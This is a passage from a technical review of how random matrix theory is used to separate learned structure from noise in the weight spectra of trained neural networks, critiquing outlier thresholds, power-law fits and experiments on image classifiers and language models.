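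σ̂² = median(s²) / (1 + γ), with γ = N/M.

This formula assumes that the median squared singular value is at the midpoint of the bulk. In units of Mσ², the bulk runs from (√γ − 1)² to (√γ + 1)², so its midpoint is 1 + γ. The median is lower because the squared singular values are concentrated towards the lower edge. For a square matrix, the bulk runs from 0 to 4 and the midpoint is 2, but the median is 0.653. The estimate of σ² is therefore about a third of the true value, and σ is 43% too low.

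Dewage and colleagues describe their threshold as the standard Marchenko–Pastur edge. If this means σ̂²(1 + √γ)², the estimated edge for a square matrix of pure noise is 57% of the true one. By the quarter-circle law, 31% of the matrix's singular values lie above that estimated edge. The share is 13% for a 4:1 matrix and 9% for a 7:1 matrix. The table compares these predictions for pure noise with the published averages per layer. Its last two columns give the share of the matrix's squared norm held by the supposed outliers.

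| Matrix | Shape | Count, pure noise | Count, reported | Norm share, pure noise | Norm share, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,290 | 1,519 | 72% | 87.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, value | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,290 | 1,392 | 72% | 79.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, key | 4,096 × 1,024 | 137 | 341 | 25% | 75.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 137 | 219 | 25% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, value | 1,536 × 256 | 26 | 27 | 18% | 18.2% |
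| Qwen2.5-0.5B, value | 896 × 128 | 11 | 13 | 15% | 15.6% |

The value matrices of the two small Qwen models match pure noise almost exactly in both count and norm share, so Dewage and colleagues probably used this edge. In LLaMA-2-7B, noise alone would account for 85% to 93% of the reported counts.

The error also changes the comparison between models. In LLaMA-2-7B, every attention head has its own query, key and value weights. LLaMA-3-8B uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, so its key and value matrices are a quarter as wide. Dewage and colleagues report that value matrices have 6 to 27 times fewer outliers under grouped-query attention. They suggest that the structure in these matrices is spread over many singular values instead of concentrated in a few.

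The reported count for value matrices drops from 1,392 in LLaMA-2-7B to 219 in LLaMA-3-8B, a factor of 6.4. Much of this drop follows from the change in the matrices' shape. For pure noise, the same change would reduce the count from 1,290 to 137, a factor of 9.4, because narrower matrices have fewer singular values to count and the formula's error is smaller for them.

Comparisons between matrices of the same shape are safer. In LLaMA-3-8B, the key matrices have 341 singular values above the threshold and the value matrices have 219, so their spectra differ. The gap of 122 shows only that the singular values of the key matrices are more widely spread relative to their median. It is not a count of additional learned directions, because the threshold lies inside the noise bulk.

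The error in σ² is largest for square matrices, the most common shape in Dewage and colleagues' sample, where it reaches a factor of three. They call the threshold approximate and acknowledge that the exact median "differs slightly from this formula", but they expect problems mainly for matrices with unusual aspect ratios. Dividing the median by Nμ instead of 1 + γ corrects the error, and any standard numerical integration routine can compute μ.

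### Calibration on known matrices

One test on a random matrix would have revealed the problem. A 4,096 by 4,096 Gaussian matrix should usually have no outliers, but the formula would have given about 1,290. Researchers can catch most errors of this kind by testing their complete procedure on matrices for which they know the correct result before applying it to trained weights.

The first part of the routine uses pure noise:

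1. Generate Gaussian matrices with exactly the same shape as the trained one.
2. Run the same code on each of them, including any reshaping, subtraction of the mean, estimation of σ and Tracy–Widom correction.
3. Record the ratio σ̂/σ, the share of matrices with at least one outlier and the average number of outliers per matrix.

With a test at the 5% level, about 5% of the matrices should have an outlier. The standard error of the measured rate is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 draws and 1.5 with 200. The matrices should have the same dimensions as the trained one, not just the same aspect ratio. The same relative error in σ distorts the outlier rate more for larger matrices, so an estimator that fails badly at full size can pass on small ones.

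Pure noise contains hardly any outliers, so testing on it cannot reveal the biases they cause. The second part therefore adds known spikes. The researcher draws a random unit input direction and a random unit output direction, multiplies their outer product by a strength θ and adds the result to the noise. For Gaussian noise, the choice of directions does not affect the distribution of the singular values. The strengths should range from just below the spike threshold σ(NM)^(1/4) to several times that value, because any method looks good when tested only on strong spikes.

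The number of spikes should vary too, from a single spike up to the share of outliers the method reports for the trained matrix. The table below gives the expected results for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with an exact σ and with a σ̂ that is 5.6% too high, which is the error median matching makes when 5% of the singular values are outliers. The expected positions come from Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formula, which holds for a few spikes, so they are approximate when there are many.

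| Spike strength | Expected singular value | Exact σ (threshold 128.1σ) | σ̂ 5.6% too high (threshold 135.3σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60σ | none outside the bulk | undetectable | undetectable |
| 70σ | 128.5σ | usually found | missed |
| 80σ | 131.2σ | found | missed |
| 100σ | 141.0σ | found | found |

The two missed spikes should count as failures of the estimator, but the spike of 60σ should not, because no test based on the largest singular value can reliably detect it. An overall detection rate alone would hide this difference, so the results should list false outliers per noise matrix and missed spikes by strength.

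Nishikawa and colleagues ran a related test with planted signals. They added two spikes, with strengths of 3σ√N and 2σ√N, to noise matrices of up to 1,000 by 500 and found that the singular vectors closely matched the theoretical prediction. For the weaker spike at the largest size, the average squared cosine was 0.860 and the prediction was 0.861. However, σ was known to be 1, and the spikes were about 3.6 and 2.4 times the detection threshold. The test confirmed the formula for the vectors but did not compare BEMA with Gaussian broadening, which would have required using each method to estimate σ and count the spikes.

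The routine also needs noise that resembles the trained matrix. If its rows have unequal variances, the researcher can multiply each row of the Gaussian matrix by the corresponding standard deviation and repeat the first part. A method that passes when the row variances are equal but reports dozens of outliers when they are unequal is unsuitable for that matrix, even if it estimates the average variance perfectly. Learned directions also contribute to the measured row variances, so this control can hide some real outliers. The researcher can use the planted spikes to measure how many.

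## Experiments on networks trained from a known random start

Researchers who train a network themselves can save every weight matrix before the first step. They then know the initial σ exactly and can track how the spectrum changes from pure noise, so any departure from the initial Marchenko–Pastur curve must have arisen during training. They can also vary one factor at a time, such as the batch size or the labels. If they generate the data from a known rule, they can check whether an outlier points in the direction the network had to learn.

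The initial σ is only a starting point, however, because the noise level can change during training.

### Early experiments on image classifiers

Martin and Mahoney trained several small networks and compared their spectra with the noise prediction. In one layer, the squared upper edge was near 3.2 before training, and the largest squared singular value was near 7.2 afterward. The largest singular value was therefore about 1.5 times the initial edge, a gap far too large to be an edge fluctuation.

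They also retrained LeNet5, a small image classifier from the 1990s, on MNIST. After training, its 2,450 by 500 layer had a fitted squared edge of about 3.5 and clear outliers between about 5 and 25. If the layer was initialized with the Glorot scheme, which they used for other networks, its squared edge started at 3.50. In that case the bulk hardly moved during training, and the layer is a good example of noise plus a few spikes.

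Their most detailed experiment used a small version of the image classifier AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-10. They changed only the batch size (the number of images per training step), from 500 down to 2, and pooled ten runs for each setting. With batches of 250 or more, the spectrum of the 4,096 by 384 layer still looked like noise, even though the networks had learned to classify images. At a batch size of 100, some singular values appeared just above the edge, and at 32 they were clearly separate from the bulk. At 2, the spectrum was heavy-tailed.

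Martin and Mahoney concluded that small batches let a network pick up finer correlations in the data. But they kept the learning rate at 0.01 throughout. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 100 steps with batches of 500 and 25,000 with batches of 2, so the small-batch networks took far more steps, and each step was noisier. The experiment does not separate these effects from better learning.

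Even with a known random start, the number of outliers in this layer depended on how the Marchenko–Pastur curve was fitted. At a batch size of 16, Martin and Mahoney counted 9 outliers when they matched the curve to the visible edge of the bulk, and 18 when they matched it to the density just below that edge.

Thamm and colleagues looked for signs of learning inside the bulk. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, also on CIFAR-10. After training, the second hidden layer had nearly the same bulk as before, with a few singular values above it. The gaps between neighbouring singular values in this layer fitted the known distribution for a random matrix well (p = 0.40). Most of the layer's singular vectors also passed a test for whether their entries look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, as they would in a random matrix. The vectors that clearly failed belonged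 to the largest singular values.

The failures are good evidence that training changed the top directions. Passing the test is weaker evidence that training left the other directions unchanged, because a learned direction also passes if it spreads over many units and its entries happen to look Gaussian. Thamm and colleagues also trained networks in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely change. These networks matched the noise predictions, while networks whose weights changed more did not. Networks between the two extremes had the best accuracy on new images.

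### Difficult tasks change more of the spectrum

Meng and Yao varied the difficulty of the task by generating Gaussian data in two, five or eight classes and changing the distance between the class centres. After 248 passes over the data, networks trained on well-separated classes had a Marchenko–Pastur bulk with a few outliers. As the classes moved closer together, the bulk departed from the Marchenko–Pastur curve and eventually became heavy-tailed. In one 1,024 by 512 layer trained on eight classes, the bulk matched the curve when the centres were more than about 5 noise standard deviations apart and was heavy-tailed when they were less than about 2.5 apart. At the same separation, more classes made heavy tails more likely.

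On easy data with eight classes, the outliers typically formed a group of seven, sometimes with one more on its own. The differences between eight class centres span seven dimensions, which explains the group of seven, and Meng and Yao attribute the extra outlier to the overall mean of the data. Martin and Mahoney's count of 9 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 fits this pattern, but their alternative count of 18 does not.

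For networks trained on real images with a batch size of 16, Meng and Yao report noise-like spectra for three designs on MNIST and heavy-tailed spectra for the same three on CIFAR-10. However, their detailed description puts two of the MNIST networks in an intermediate category at that batch size, and one of the CIFAR-10 networks becomes noise-like when the batches are large.

Heavy-tailed spectra appeared both in CIFAR-10 networks that classified 64% to 81% of test images correctly and in networks that overfitted poorly separated Gaussian classes. Meng and Yao therefore use the departure from noise as a signal to stop training. They measure the area between the histogram of squared singular values and the fitted Marchenko–Pastur density, and stop when it exceeds 0.4√(ln M)/M^(1/3) at three checks in a row. This limit is 0.125 for a layer with M = 512 singular values. On the synthetic data,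 the rule stopped training when test accuracy was much higher than it was at the end of a full run.

### An outlier that points along the learned direction

With real images, nobody knows in advance which direction a layer should learn, so Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) used synthetic data in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*. A "teacher" function produced the labels, mostly from each example's component along one fixed direction. They trained a two-layer network with 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units on 2,000 examples, using different training methods but starting from the same weights each time.

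| Training method | Learning rate | Spectrum after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5.0 | unchanged bulk | 0.364 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | unchanged bulk | 0.369 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22.0 | bulk and one outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | heavy-tailed | 0.211 |
| Linear approximation around the starting weights | none | not applicable | 0.319 |

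Wang and colleagues repeated the training with stochastic gradient descent at many learning rates, each time until the training loss was below 0.00001. At low rates, the largest singular value stayed at the initial edge, and its input direction was nearly unrelated to the teacher's. Above a threshold rate, the singular value left the bulk and its input direction turned towards the teacher's. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that an outlier can correspond to a learned direction, because they knew the teacher's direction independently of the spectrum.

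The networks without an outlier also learned, explaining 61% and 64% of the variance in new labels, compared with 76% for the network with the outlier.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the bulk stays the same under small gradient steps if the network is wide enough and its second layer is frozen. Under these conditions, training changes the weights very little in total. For an N by M matrix whose entries start with variance one, the squared changes of all the weights add up to at most a constant times N, while the squared entries add up to about NM. The squared changes of the singular values cannot add up to more than the squared changes of the weights. If this total is spread evenly over all M singular values, each moves by a roughly constant amount, which is negligible compared with typical values of order √N. If it is concentrated in one singular value, that value could move by an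 amount proportional to √N. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bulk keeps its shape but does not rule out an outlier.

Despite the Adam result, a heavy-tailed spectrum is not always better than a single outlier. One of Wang and colleagues' networks developed a heavy-tailed spectrum under stochastic gradient descent and predicted new labels less accurately than always guessing the average label would have. In another experiment, the teacher used five directions. The top 100 input directions of the network trained with Adam aligned with those five much better than the top 100 of the other networks did. Accuracy depended on this alignment, and the heavy tail contained many more directions than the teacher used.

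### True and shuffled labels

A network can also fit data that contain nothing to learn. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, trained two networks of the same design on MNIST, one with the true labels and one with random labels. Each had hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. Both reached more than 99% accuracy on their training images, but the second could do so only by memorizing them. It scored 9.9% on new images, about what guessing would give.

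For both networks, Loftus compared the 784 by 512 first layer with its state before training. He estimated σ from the initial matrix and counted every singular value above the resulting edge as an outlier.

| Measure | Before training | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | – | 98.3% | 9.9% |
| Singular values above the initial edge | 0% | 6.4% (33 of 512) | 76% (389 of 512) |
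| Effective rank, as a share of 512 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Distance from the best-fitting noise curve | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Tail index | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Spacing ratio | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The effective rank measures how evenly the squared norm is spread over the singular values, and equals 1 when the spread is perfectly even. The distance is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the squared singular values and that of the fitted Marchenko–Pastur curve. The tail index measures how quickly the distribution of the largest 10% of squared singular values decays, and a lower index means a heavier tail.

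The network that had learned nothing useful about digits had almost twelve times as many singular values above the initial edge as the one that could recognize them, so the outlier count does not measure how well a network will perform. The difference remained when Loftus compared the networks at equal training loss, so it does not come simply from one network having fitted its data more closely.

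The spacing ratio, which compares neighbouring gaps between squared singular values, was 0.53 before training, after learning and after memorization. This is the value for a random matrix. The result weakens the spacing test of Thamm and colleagues as evidence that the bulk contains no information, because a matrix can change drastically and still pass the test.

### Growth past a fixed edge

The 76% figure depends heavily on keeping σ at its initial value, because noise that has only grown in scale also passes the initial edge. If pure noise of this shape grows by 14%, 6.4% of its singular values lie above that edge, the same share as in the network trained on true labels. If it grows by a factor of 3.3, the share is 76%.

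Training changed the shape of the spectrum in both networks, as well as its scale. The effective rank, the tail index and the distance from the best-fitting noise curve all changed, and uniform growth cannot explain this because multiplying a matrix by a constant leaves all three the same.

The distance between the observed singular values and the fitted noise curve limits how many outliers could remain if the edge were refitted. The curve's cumulative share reaches 100% at its upper edge. In the network with shuffled labels, the observed cumulative share differs from the curve by at most 0.23, so at most 23% of the singular values, or about 118, can lie above the fitted edge. At least 270 of the 389 reported outliers therefore lie above the old edge but not the fitted one. In the network with true labels, the limit is 7%, or about 36, so most or all of its 33 outliers could remain.

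Loftus attributes the 389 outliers to the network memorizing random labels, which can require as many directions as the layer is wide. Memorization probably changes many directions, but the outlier count does not measure how many.

The pattern also depends on the layer. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Loftus found that shuffled labels lowered the effective rank of the first fully connected layer only from 0.98 to 0.93, while true labels lowered it to 0.69. In the first layer of the MNIST network, shuffled labels had caused the larger fall.

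The tail index avoids the problem of overall growth, and it tracked label quality well. Loftus trained 63 MNIST networks at 21 levels of label noise and used the index of the 512 by 256 layer to predict test accuracy at each level, fitting the prediction on the other twenty. The index explained 98% of the variation in accuracy, while the best measure based on weight size explained 15%. But when he kept the labels clean and varied the width, depth, learning rate and weight decay across 180 settings, the index explained only 17%, slightly less than the 22% explained by the total size of the weights. The index is therefore useful for detecting bad labels in a familiar training setup, but not for ranking networks in general.

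Loftus's results and those of Meng and Yao seem to disagree about heavy tails because the two studies measure different things. Loftus's tail index indicates a heavier tail for true labels than for shuffled ones, while Meng and Yao found heavy-tailed spectra for harder tasks. The index uses only the top tenth of the spectrum, where a few strong directions produce a heavy tail. Meng and Yao mainly compare the whole bulk with the noise curve, and by that measure Loftus's shuffled labels also caused the larger departure.

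### How gradient steps move the bulk

Theory gives reasons to expect the edge to move in either direction. In *From SGD to Spectra*, the random choice of training examples adds noise to every step. If this noise has independent entries of equal variance and the average gradient is negligible, the singular values follow

ds_k = 2ηD [(N − M)/(2s_k) + Σ s_k/(s_k² − s_j²)] dt + √(2ηD) dB_k,

where η is the learning rate, D the strength of the noise and B_k a random walk. The sum runs over all other singular values s_j and pushes close neighbours apart. The printed theorem has about half this drift, which is too little, because the noise must increase the expected sum of the squared singular values by 2ηD·NM per unit of time.

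A matrix that starts as noise remains noise when more noise of the same kind is added. Its variance σ² grows by 2ηD per unit of time, which raises the upper Marchenko–Pastur edge.

*From SGD to Spectra* covered image classifiers and a small GPT-2 model trained on Shakespeare. One set of spectra matched the noise curve at the start, had more values near the edge than the curve predicts after 200 batches, and showed a clear shoulder beyond the edge after 400. The bulk had also shifted right by then, so some of the values beyond the original curve may come from accumulated gradient noise.

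The theory explains the tail less well. The derived density falls roughly as exp(−cs²) for large s, with c a constant. This is faster than any power law, although the paper calls it a power-law tail, and the fitted curves predicted far too few large values. The assumption of equal noise in all directions, an acknowledged idealization, may also contribute to the error.

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, analyse a case in which the bulk shrinks. A linear network learns to copy a teacher matrix that has one nonzero singular value, equal to 1. With unlimited Gaussian data, each step of size ε replaces W with (1 − ε)W + εW*, where W* is the teacher. After t steps, the initial noise has shrunk by a factor of (1 − ε)^t and the teacher's share has grown to 1 − (1 − ε)^t. An outlier appears once

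t > ln(1 + β^(1/4) σ√N) / (−ln(1 − ε)),

where σ is the initial noise level. For β = 0.5, σ√N = 1 and ε = 0.1, this happens at the sixth step. The noise edge has by then fallen from 1.71 to 0.91, and the largest singular value is just above it.

As training continues, the noise disappears and the largest singular value approaches 1. A researcher who still used the initial edge of 1.71 would find no outlier, even though the network had learned the teacher perfectly.

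Park and colleagues also found that very large steps can produce misleading outliers. In simulations with nonlinear networks, some leading directions aligned with the teacher after the first step but lost much of that alignment within 75 steps. When the teacher is unknown, they suggest checking a direction by training from several random starts and comparing the leading singular vectors, which are similar if they reflect a shared signal and nearly perpendicular if they reflect noise. This works best for the input directions of a first layer, because each input coordinate represents the same quantity in every run. Hidden units can have different roles in different runs, so their vectors may differ even when the networks have learned the same feature.

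### Learned directions that depend on the initial noise

The usual spike theory assumes that the low-rank matrix added to the noise is independent of it. Gradient descent breaks this assumption because the update to a layer combines the layer's inputs with an error signal that depends on the outputs the initial weights produced. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) develops a theory for spikes that depend on the initial noise.

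The dependence affects how strong a spike must be to produce an outlier. For a 4,096 by 4,096 noise matrix, the upper edge is at 128σ, and an independent spike needs a strength of more than 64σ. If the spike points along the top singular vectors of the noise, its strength adds to the largest singular value, so 10σ is enough to raise it to about 138σ. A spike along the bottom singular vectors would need about 128σ. Real updates lie somewhere between these extremes, so the size of an outlier alone is not enough to determine the strength of the learned part.

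Lauditi and colleagues replace the simple threshold with an equation that accounts for how the updates respond to the initial weights. If the number of learned directions stays fixed as the network gets wider, the bulk keeps its Marchenko–Pastur shape and only the positions of the outliers change. The predictions closely matched the outliers in a small nonlinear network. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with widths of 256 to 2,048, the bulk also stayed in place while a few singular values moved out of it, and the narrowest network behaved much like the widest.

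On larger tasks, the spectra no longer looked like a fixed bulk with a few outliers. When Lauditi and colleagues trained a network of width 256 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes, the bulk shifted left and a tail grew to the right. The change was more pronounced in GPT-style language models trained on 4 billion tokens of web text.

Lauditi and colleagues suggest that the number of outputs is responsible. In a linear network with ten classes, the error signals that reach a hidden layer in one step span at most ten dimensions, so the update has rank at most ten. A language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary in this experiment had about 50,000 tokens and one of the models was only 768 units wide, so the update can affect every direction in the layer. They show that the bulk of a linear network with this many outputs generally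 loses its Marchenko–Pastur shape after one gradient step.

This explanation is plausible and consistent with the heavier tails that Meng and Yao found with more classes. But it is not yet established for full training runs, because the calculation covers only one training step of a linear network, and the language models differed from the CIFAR-10 networks in many ways besides the number of outputs. A cleaner test would be to train the same architecture twice on the same images, once with a few broad labels and once with many narrow ones.

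### Limits of small networks

The clean bulk in many small classifiers is probably the starting noise, largely intact. In a large language model, weight decay can remove almost all of the starting noise, so even a researcher with the first checkpoint could not use its σ for the final matrix.

Loftus trained for 30 passes over MNIST, and Meng and Yao for 248 passes over their data, far more than large language models usually make over most of their text. The difference between 33 and 389 outliers therefore does not predict how bad data would change a language model's spectrum.

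The expected number of outliers does not carry over to language models either. We would expect about nine outliers with ten classes, but the same reasoning gives no useful limit with tens of thousands of possible tokens. The GPT-style models of Lauditi and colleagues, with widths from 192 to 1,536, are the closest in these experiments to large language models, and they also fit the noise-plus-spike picture worst.

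## Measurements on released vision and language models

Developers usually publish only the final weights of a model, so researchers have no starting matrix for comparison and must estimate the noise level σ by fitting the trained spectrum. The batch size, weight decay and number of steps are often unknown, which makes it hard to tell whether a wide bulk comes from learning or from accumulated gradient noise. There is also no teacher vector to show which directions the network had to learn.

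### AlexNet, Inception and other early models

Martin and Mahoney surveyed image and language models current in 2018. For the layers they studied in detail, they held β fixed, adjusted σ and picked the best Marchenko–Pastur curve by eye. Their main example was AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and has three large fully connected layers.

The first of these layers, a 9,216 by 4,096 matrix, has something like a bulk. The best-fitting Marchenko–Pastur curve covers much of the spectrum, but its peak is too high. The observed density declines smoothly through the fitted edge, where a noise spectrum would drop steeply to zero, and the squared singular values extend to about 30. Adjusting β as well as σ did not produce a good fit for the second layer, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The third layer also departed strongly from the curve.

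In one layer of InceptionV3, a later image classifier, the spectrum has two peaks. A Marchenko–Pastur curve with a squared edge of about 5 fit very poorly. A curve with an edge of about 10 matched the outline better but predicted too many values near 5 and too few near zero.

Martin and Mahoney then fitted power laws to the squared singular values λ of 24 layers from image models and 82 layers from language-processing models in the AllenNLP library. In these power laws, the density of λ falls as λ^(−α) above some minimum value. More than 80% of the exponents α were between 2 and 4. They also compared the power law with four other curves on the image models, and the best fit was always either the power law or a version of it with an exponential cutoff.

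They concluded that large, well-trained networks have no scale that separates signal from noise, unlike the small LeNet5, whose spectrum has a clean bulk and a few spikes.

### The dispute over the power law

Thamm and colleagues tested the same claim with a Hill plot. They took the share of squared singular values above each value, computed its local slope on logarithmic axes, and averaged the slope over 20 neighbouring values. A power law has the same slope everywhere, so its Hill plot is flat. The second layer of AlexNet had no flat stretch. In the third fully connected layer of VGG19, another image classifier, the slope was about 1 for intermediate values and about 2 for the largest ones, so no single exponent describes the tail.

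They also calculated how often data drawn from the fitted power law would match it as badly as the real spectrum did. Six of the layers they tested also appear in Martin and Mahoney's survey:

| Layer | Shape | Exponent α | Best curve, Martin and Mahoney | p-value, Thamm and colleagues | Power law rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, first | 9,216 × 4,096 | 2.29 | power law | 0.0004 | yes |
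| AlexNet, second | 4,096 × 4,096 | 2.25 | power law | 0.0004 | yes |
| AlexNet, third | 4,096 × 1,000 | 3.02 | power law | 0.999 | no |
| VGG19, first | 25,088 × 4,096 | 2.27 | power law | 0.0011 | yes |
| VGG19, second | 4,096 × 4,096 | 2.19 | power law | 0.0007 | yes |
| VGG19, third | 4,096 × 1,000 | 2.07 | with cutoff | 0.059 | yes, cutoff fits better |

With two layers from smaller networks that they trained themselves, they rejected the power law in six of eight cases.

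The two groups obtained identical exponents, so they disagree only about what the fits show. Martin and Mahoney looked for the best fit among five curves, but the best of five can still fit poorly. Thamm and colleagues tested whether the power law fits at all, which is the right test for the claim that the spectrum follows one.

Their test is probably too lenient because it compares the spectrum with independent draws from a power law. Singular values repel each other, so they follow their density more closely than independent draws would. This makes the rejections more convincing and the p-value of 0.999 less impressive.

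But a test on thousands of values can reject a curve that is only slightly off. In AlexNet's first layer, the fitted and observed cumulative shares differ by at most 5 percentage points. The exponent can still usefully summarize how slowly the spectrum declines, and Thamm and colleagues accept it as a heuristic.

*Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) cites earlier statistical work showing that no test can reliably distinguish a power law from a log-normal distribution unless the sample is exceptionally large. It therefore compares the power law with an exponential. A better fit than the exponential is weak evidence for a power law, because many other curves also fall more slowly than an exponential.

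### Counting outliers without an edge

Thamm and colleagues also describe the tails as heavy, so the main problem for the noise test remains whichever side of the dispute is right. Without a visible edge, the number of outliers depends on where the researcher decides the bulk ends.

In LeNet5, the fitted squared edge is about 3.5 and the clear outliers start near 5, with few values in between, so raising the edge from 3.5 to 5 hardly changes the number of outliers. If a tail follows a power law with AlexNet's exponent of 2.25, the number of values above λ falls as λ^(−1.25), and raising the edge by the same proportion removes 36% of the outliers. Raising the edge this much takes only a 20% increase in σ, which can easily happen when someone chooses the fit by eye. For the InceptionV3 layer, the two edges that Martin and Mahoney tried differ by a factor of two.

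Their summary measure for a layer, the squared edge divided by the largest squared singular value, does not solve this. When no Marchenko–Pastur curve fits, they set the edge to zero by convention, so every nonzero singular value lies above it.

The singular vectors offer a partial alternative. In the first fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG19, Thamm and colleagues found that vectors with small and intermediate singular values mostly looked random, while those with large singular values did not. This supports the idea that learning is concentrated in the largest singular values, even where the density has no edge. But the vectors become less random gradually, so they do not give an exact count either.

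### Newer models of the heavy tail

In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) concede much of the statistical criticism. They note that other distributions can be indistinguishable from power laws in practice, and model trained weight spectra with a tail of the form λ^(−α)e^(−bλ), a power law with an exponential cutoff. This form fits VGG19's third layer better than a pure power law, but the comparison was inconclusive for most of the other layers that Thamm and colleagues tested.

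The cutoff lies near λ = 1/b, where the tail begins to fall faster, and does not mark an edge between noise and learned directions. A single distribution, the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur law, describes the whole spectrum, and its parameter κ controls how strongly the eigenvalues repel each other. More structure in the matrix means a lower κ and a heavier tail, even if no entry is unusually large.

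If this link between repulsion and heavy tails holds for neighbouring singular values, heavy-tailed layers should show weak repulsion. Thamm and colleagues measured repulsion on a scale where 0 means independent values and 1 matches an ordinary random matrix. The fully connected layers of AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19 scored between 0.83 and 0.99. These measurements are evidence against the model's explanation of the spectrum's overall shape, though the model may still describe that shape well.

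*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) uses the same distribution and states that it often models trained weights well. This claim relies on the result of Hodgkinson and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm that result.

### Which transformer matrices leave the bulk

Transformer matrices depart from noise in different ways, and the differences can be large even within a single model. Berlyand and colleagues show two matrices from a trained vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The fitted Marchenko–Pastur bulk contains 99.73% of one matrix's spectrum but only 73% of the other's.

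Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, examined the weight matrices of three language models: BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. They set σ for each matrix from its total variance, because strong regularization had changed the scale of some Llama matrices. For a matrix of noise plus spikes, this choice can hide outliers but not create them.

In all three models, the query matrices departed much more from the noise curve than the attention-output matrices, which combine the results of the attention heads. The two types have the same shape within each model, so shape cannot explain the difference. In the tenth block of both Pythia and Llama, the key and value matrices also had clear outliers, while the singular values of the attention-output matrix stayed inside the bulk. Later blocks tended to depart more. In Pythia, for example, block 20 had many more large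 singular values than block 2. Staats and colleagues show the departures as histograms and do not count outliers. Dewage and colleagues count them, but their threshold lies inside the noise bulk.

To check whether the outliers are related to the data, Staats and colleagues ran text through the models and recorded the inputs to each layer. They computed the eigenvectors of the inputs' covariance matrix, which are the main directions in which the inputs vary. For each singular vector of the weight matrix, they took the largest cosine with any of these directions.

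In one BERT matrix, vectors outside the bulk reached cosines above 0.5, far more than the 0.12 or so that a random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions would typically reach. The overlap was much lower inside the bulk. Llama's query matrix showed the same pattern for its largest singular values. This is good evidence that the outliers reflect structure in the data, and obtaining it requires only the final weights and some text.

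The evidence is weaker that a matrix whose spectrum lies inside the bulk has learned little. Pythia's developers released checkpoints from throughout training, so its history is partly known. After 1,000 steps, the leading directions of every matrix type in block 10 already overlapped with the data, but the attention-output matrix later lost this overlap. Someone with only the final weights might wrongly conclude that this matrix had stayed close to its random start.

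### Departures at the small end

A test of the upper edge cannot detect a direction that training has suppressed. Only rectangular matrices have a lower edge above zero, and Martin and Mahoney had already found departures at that edge. The smallest singular value was close to zero in 6 of their 24 image-model layers, and below 0.00001 in 4 of those 6.

Staats and colleagues found similar departures in rectangular transformer matrices. In a feed-forward layer, the up-projection expands the input to a larger width and the down-projection reduces it again. In Pythia's tenth block, both matrices had outliers below the bulk. In Llama, the up-projection had them too, along with the gate matrix, which controls how much of each expanded signal passes on, and the key and value matrices, which are narrower than the query matrix. The smallest singular values of Pythia's down-projection began to overlap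 with the data only late in training.

Estimating σ from the total variance is riskier at the lower edge. An estimate that is too high raises both edges, which makes the upper test stricter but leaves some noise singular values below the lower edge. Suppose a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix has σ = 0.02 and a few large outliers that hold 20% of its squared norm. The lower edge rises from 0.64 to 0.72, and about 33 singular values of pure noise fall below it. The position of the small values alone could therefore be misleading, so the overlap with the data is essential evidence.

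However, the overlap is also limited, because it takes the best match among all directions of the data, including those in which the inputs hardly vary. To test whether the small singular values matter when the model runs, Staats and colleagues divided the singular values of each Pythia matrix into ten equal groups by size. They set one group at a time to zero in all matrices of one type and measured how much worse the model predicted text.

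Removing the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage in every matrix type. In the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle of the spectrum. A compression method that always discards the smallest singular values first would discard some of the more useful ones.

In a second experiment, Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, training the existing model further to answer yes/no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning changed the final accuracy by no more than it varied between runs, while removing them after fine-tuning lowered it sharply. They concluded that the small values become important only through fine-tuning.

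This does not follow from the experiment, because fine-tuning could repair the damage in the model that lost its small values first, while the other model was not trained after the removal. Training both models equally after the removal would separate the two explanations. The Pythia results also count against the stronger conclusion, since small values mattered there without any fine-tuning on a task.

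The abstract of the final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* claims more narrowly that, after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth of the singular values can be the third most influential part of the spectrum. The earlier version also suggested that removing small singular values could erase a model's alignment (its training to behave as its developers intend). This remains speculation because the BERT experiment measured only accuracy in answering questions.

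### Comparing layers of different shapes

Some methods use the tail exponent to decide how to treat each layer. AlphaPruning removes more weights from layers with light tails, which it takes to be poorly trained, and TempBalance gives such layers a higher learning rate. Both estimate the exponent from the k largest of the squared singular values λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … with the Hill formula

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λₖ₊₁),

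where the sum runs from i = 1 to k.

The formula gives a number even for pure noise, and that number depends on the shape of the matrix. If k covers half of the spectrum, the Marchenko–Pastur law implies these values:

| Shape of the noise matrix | β | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 1 | 2.1 |
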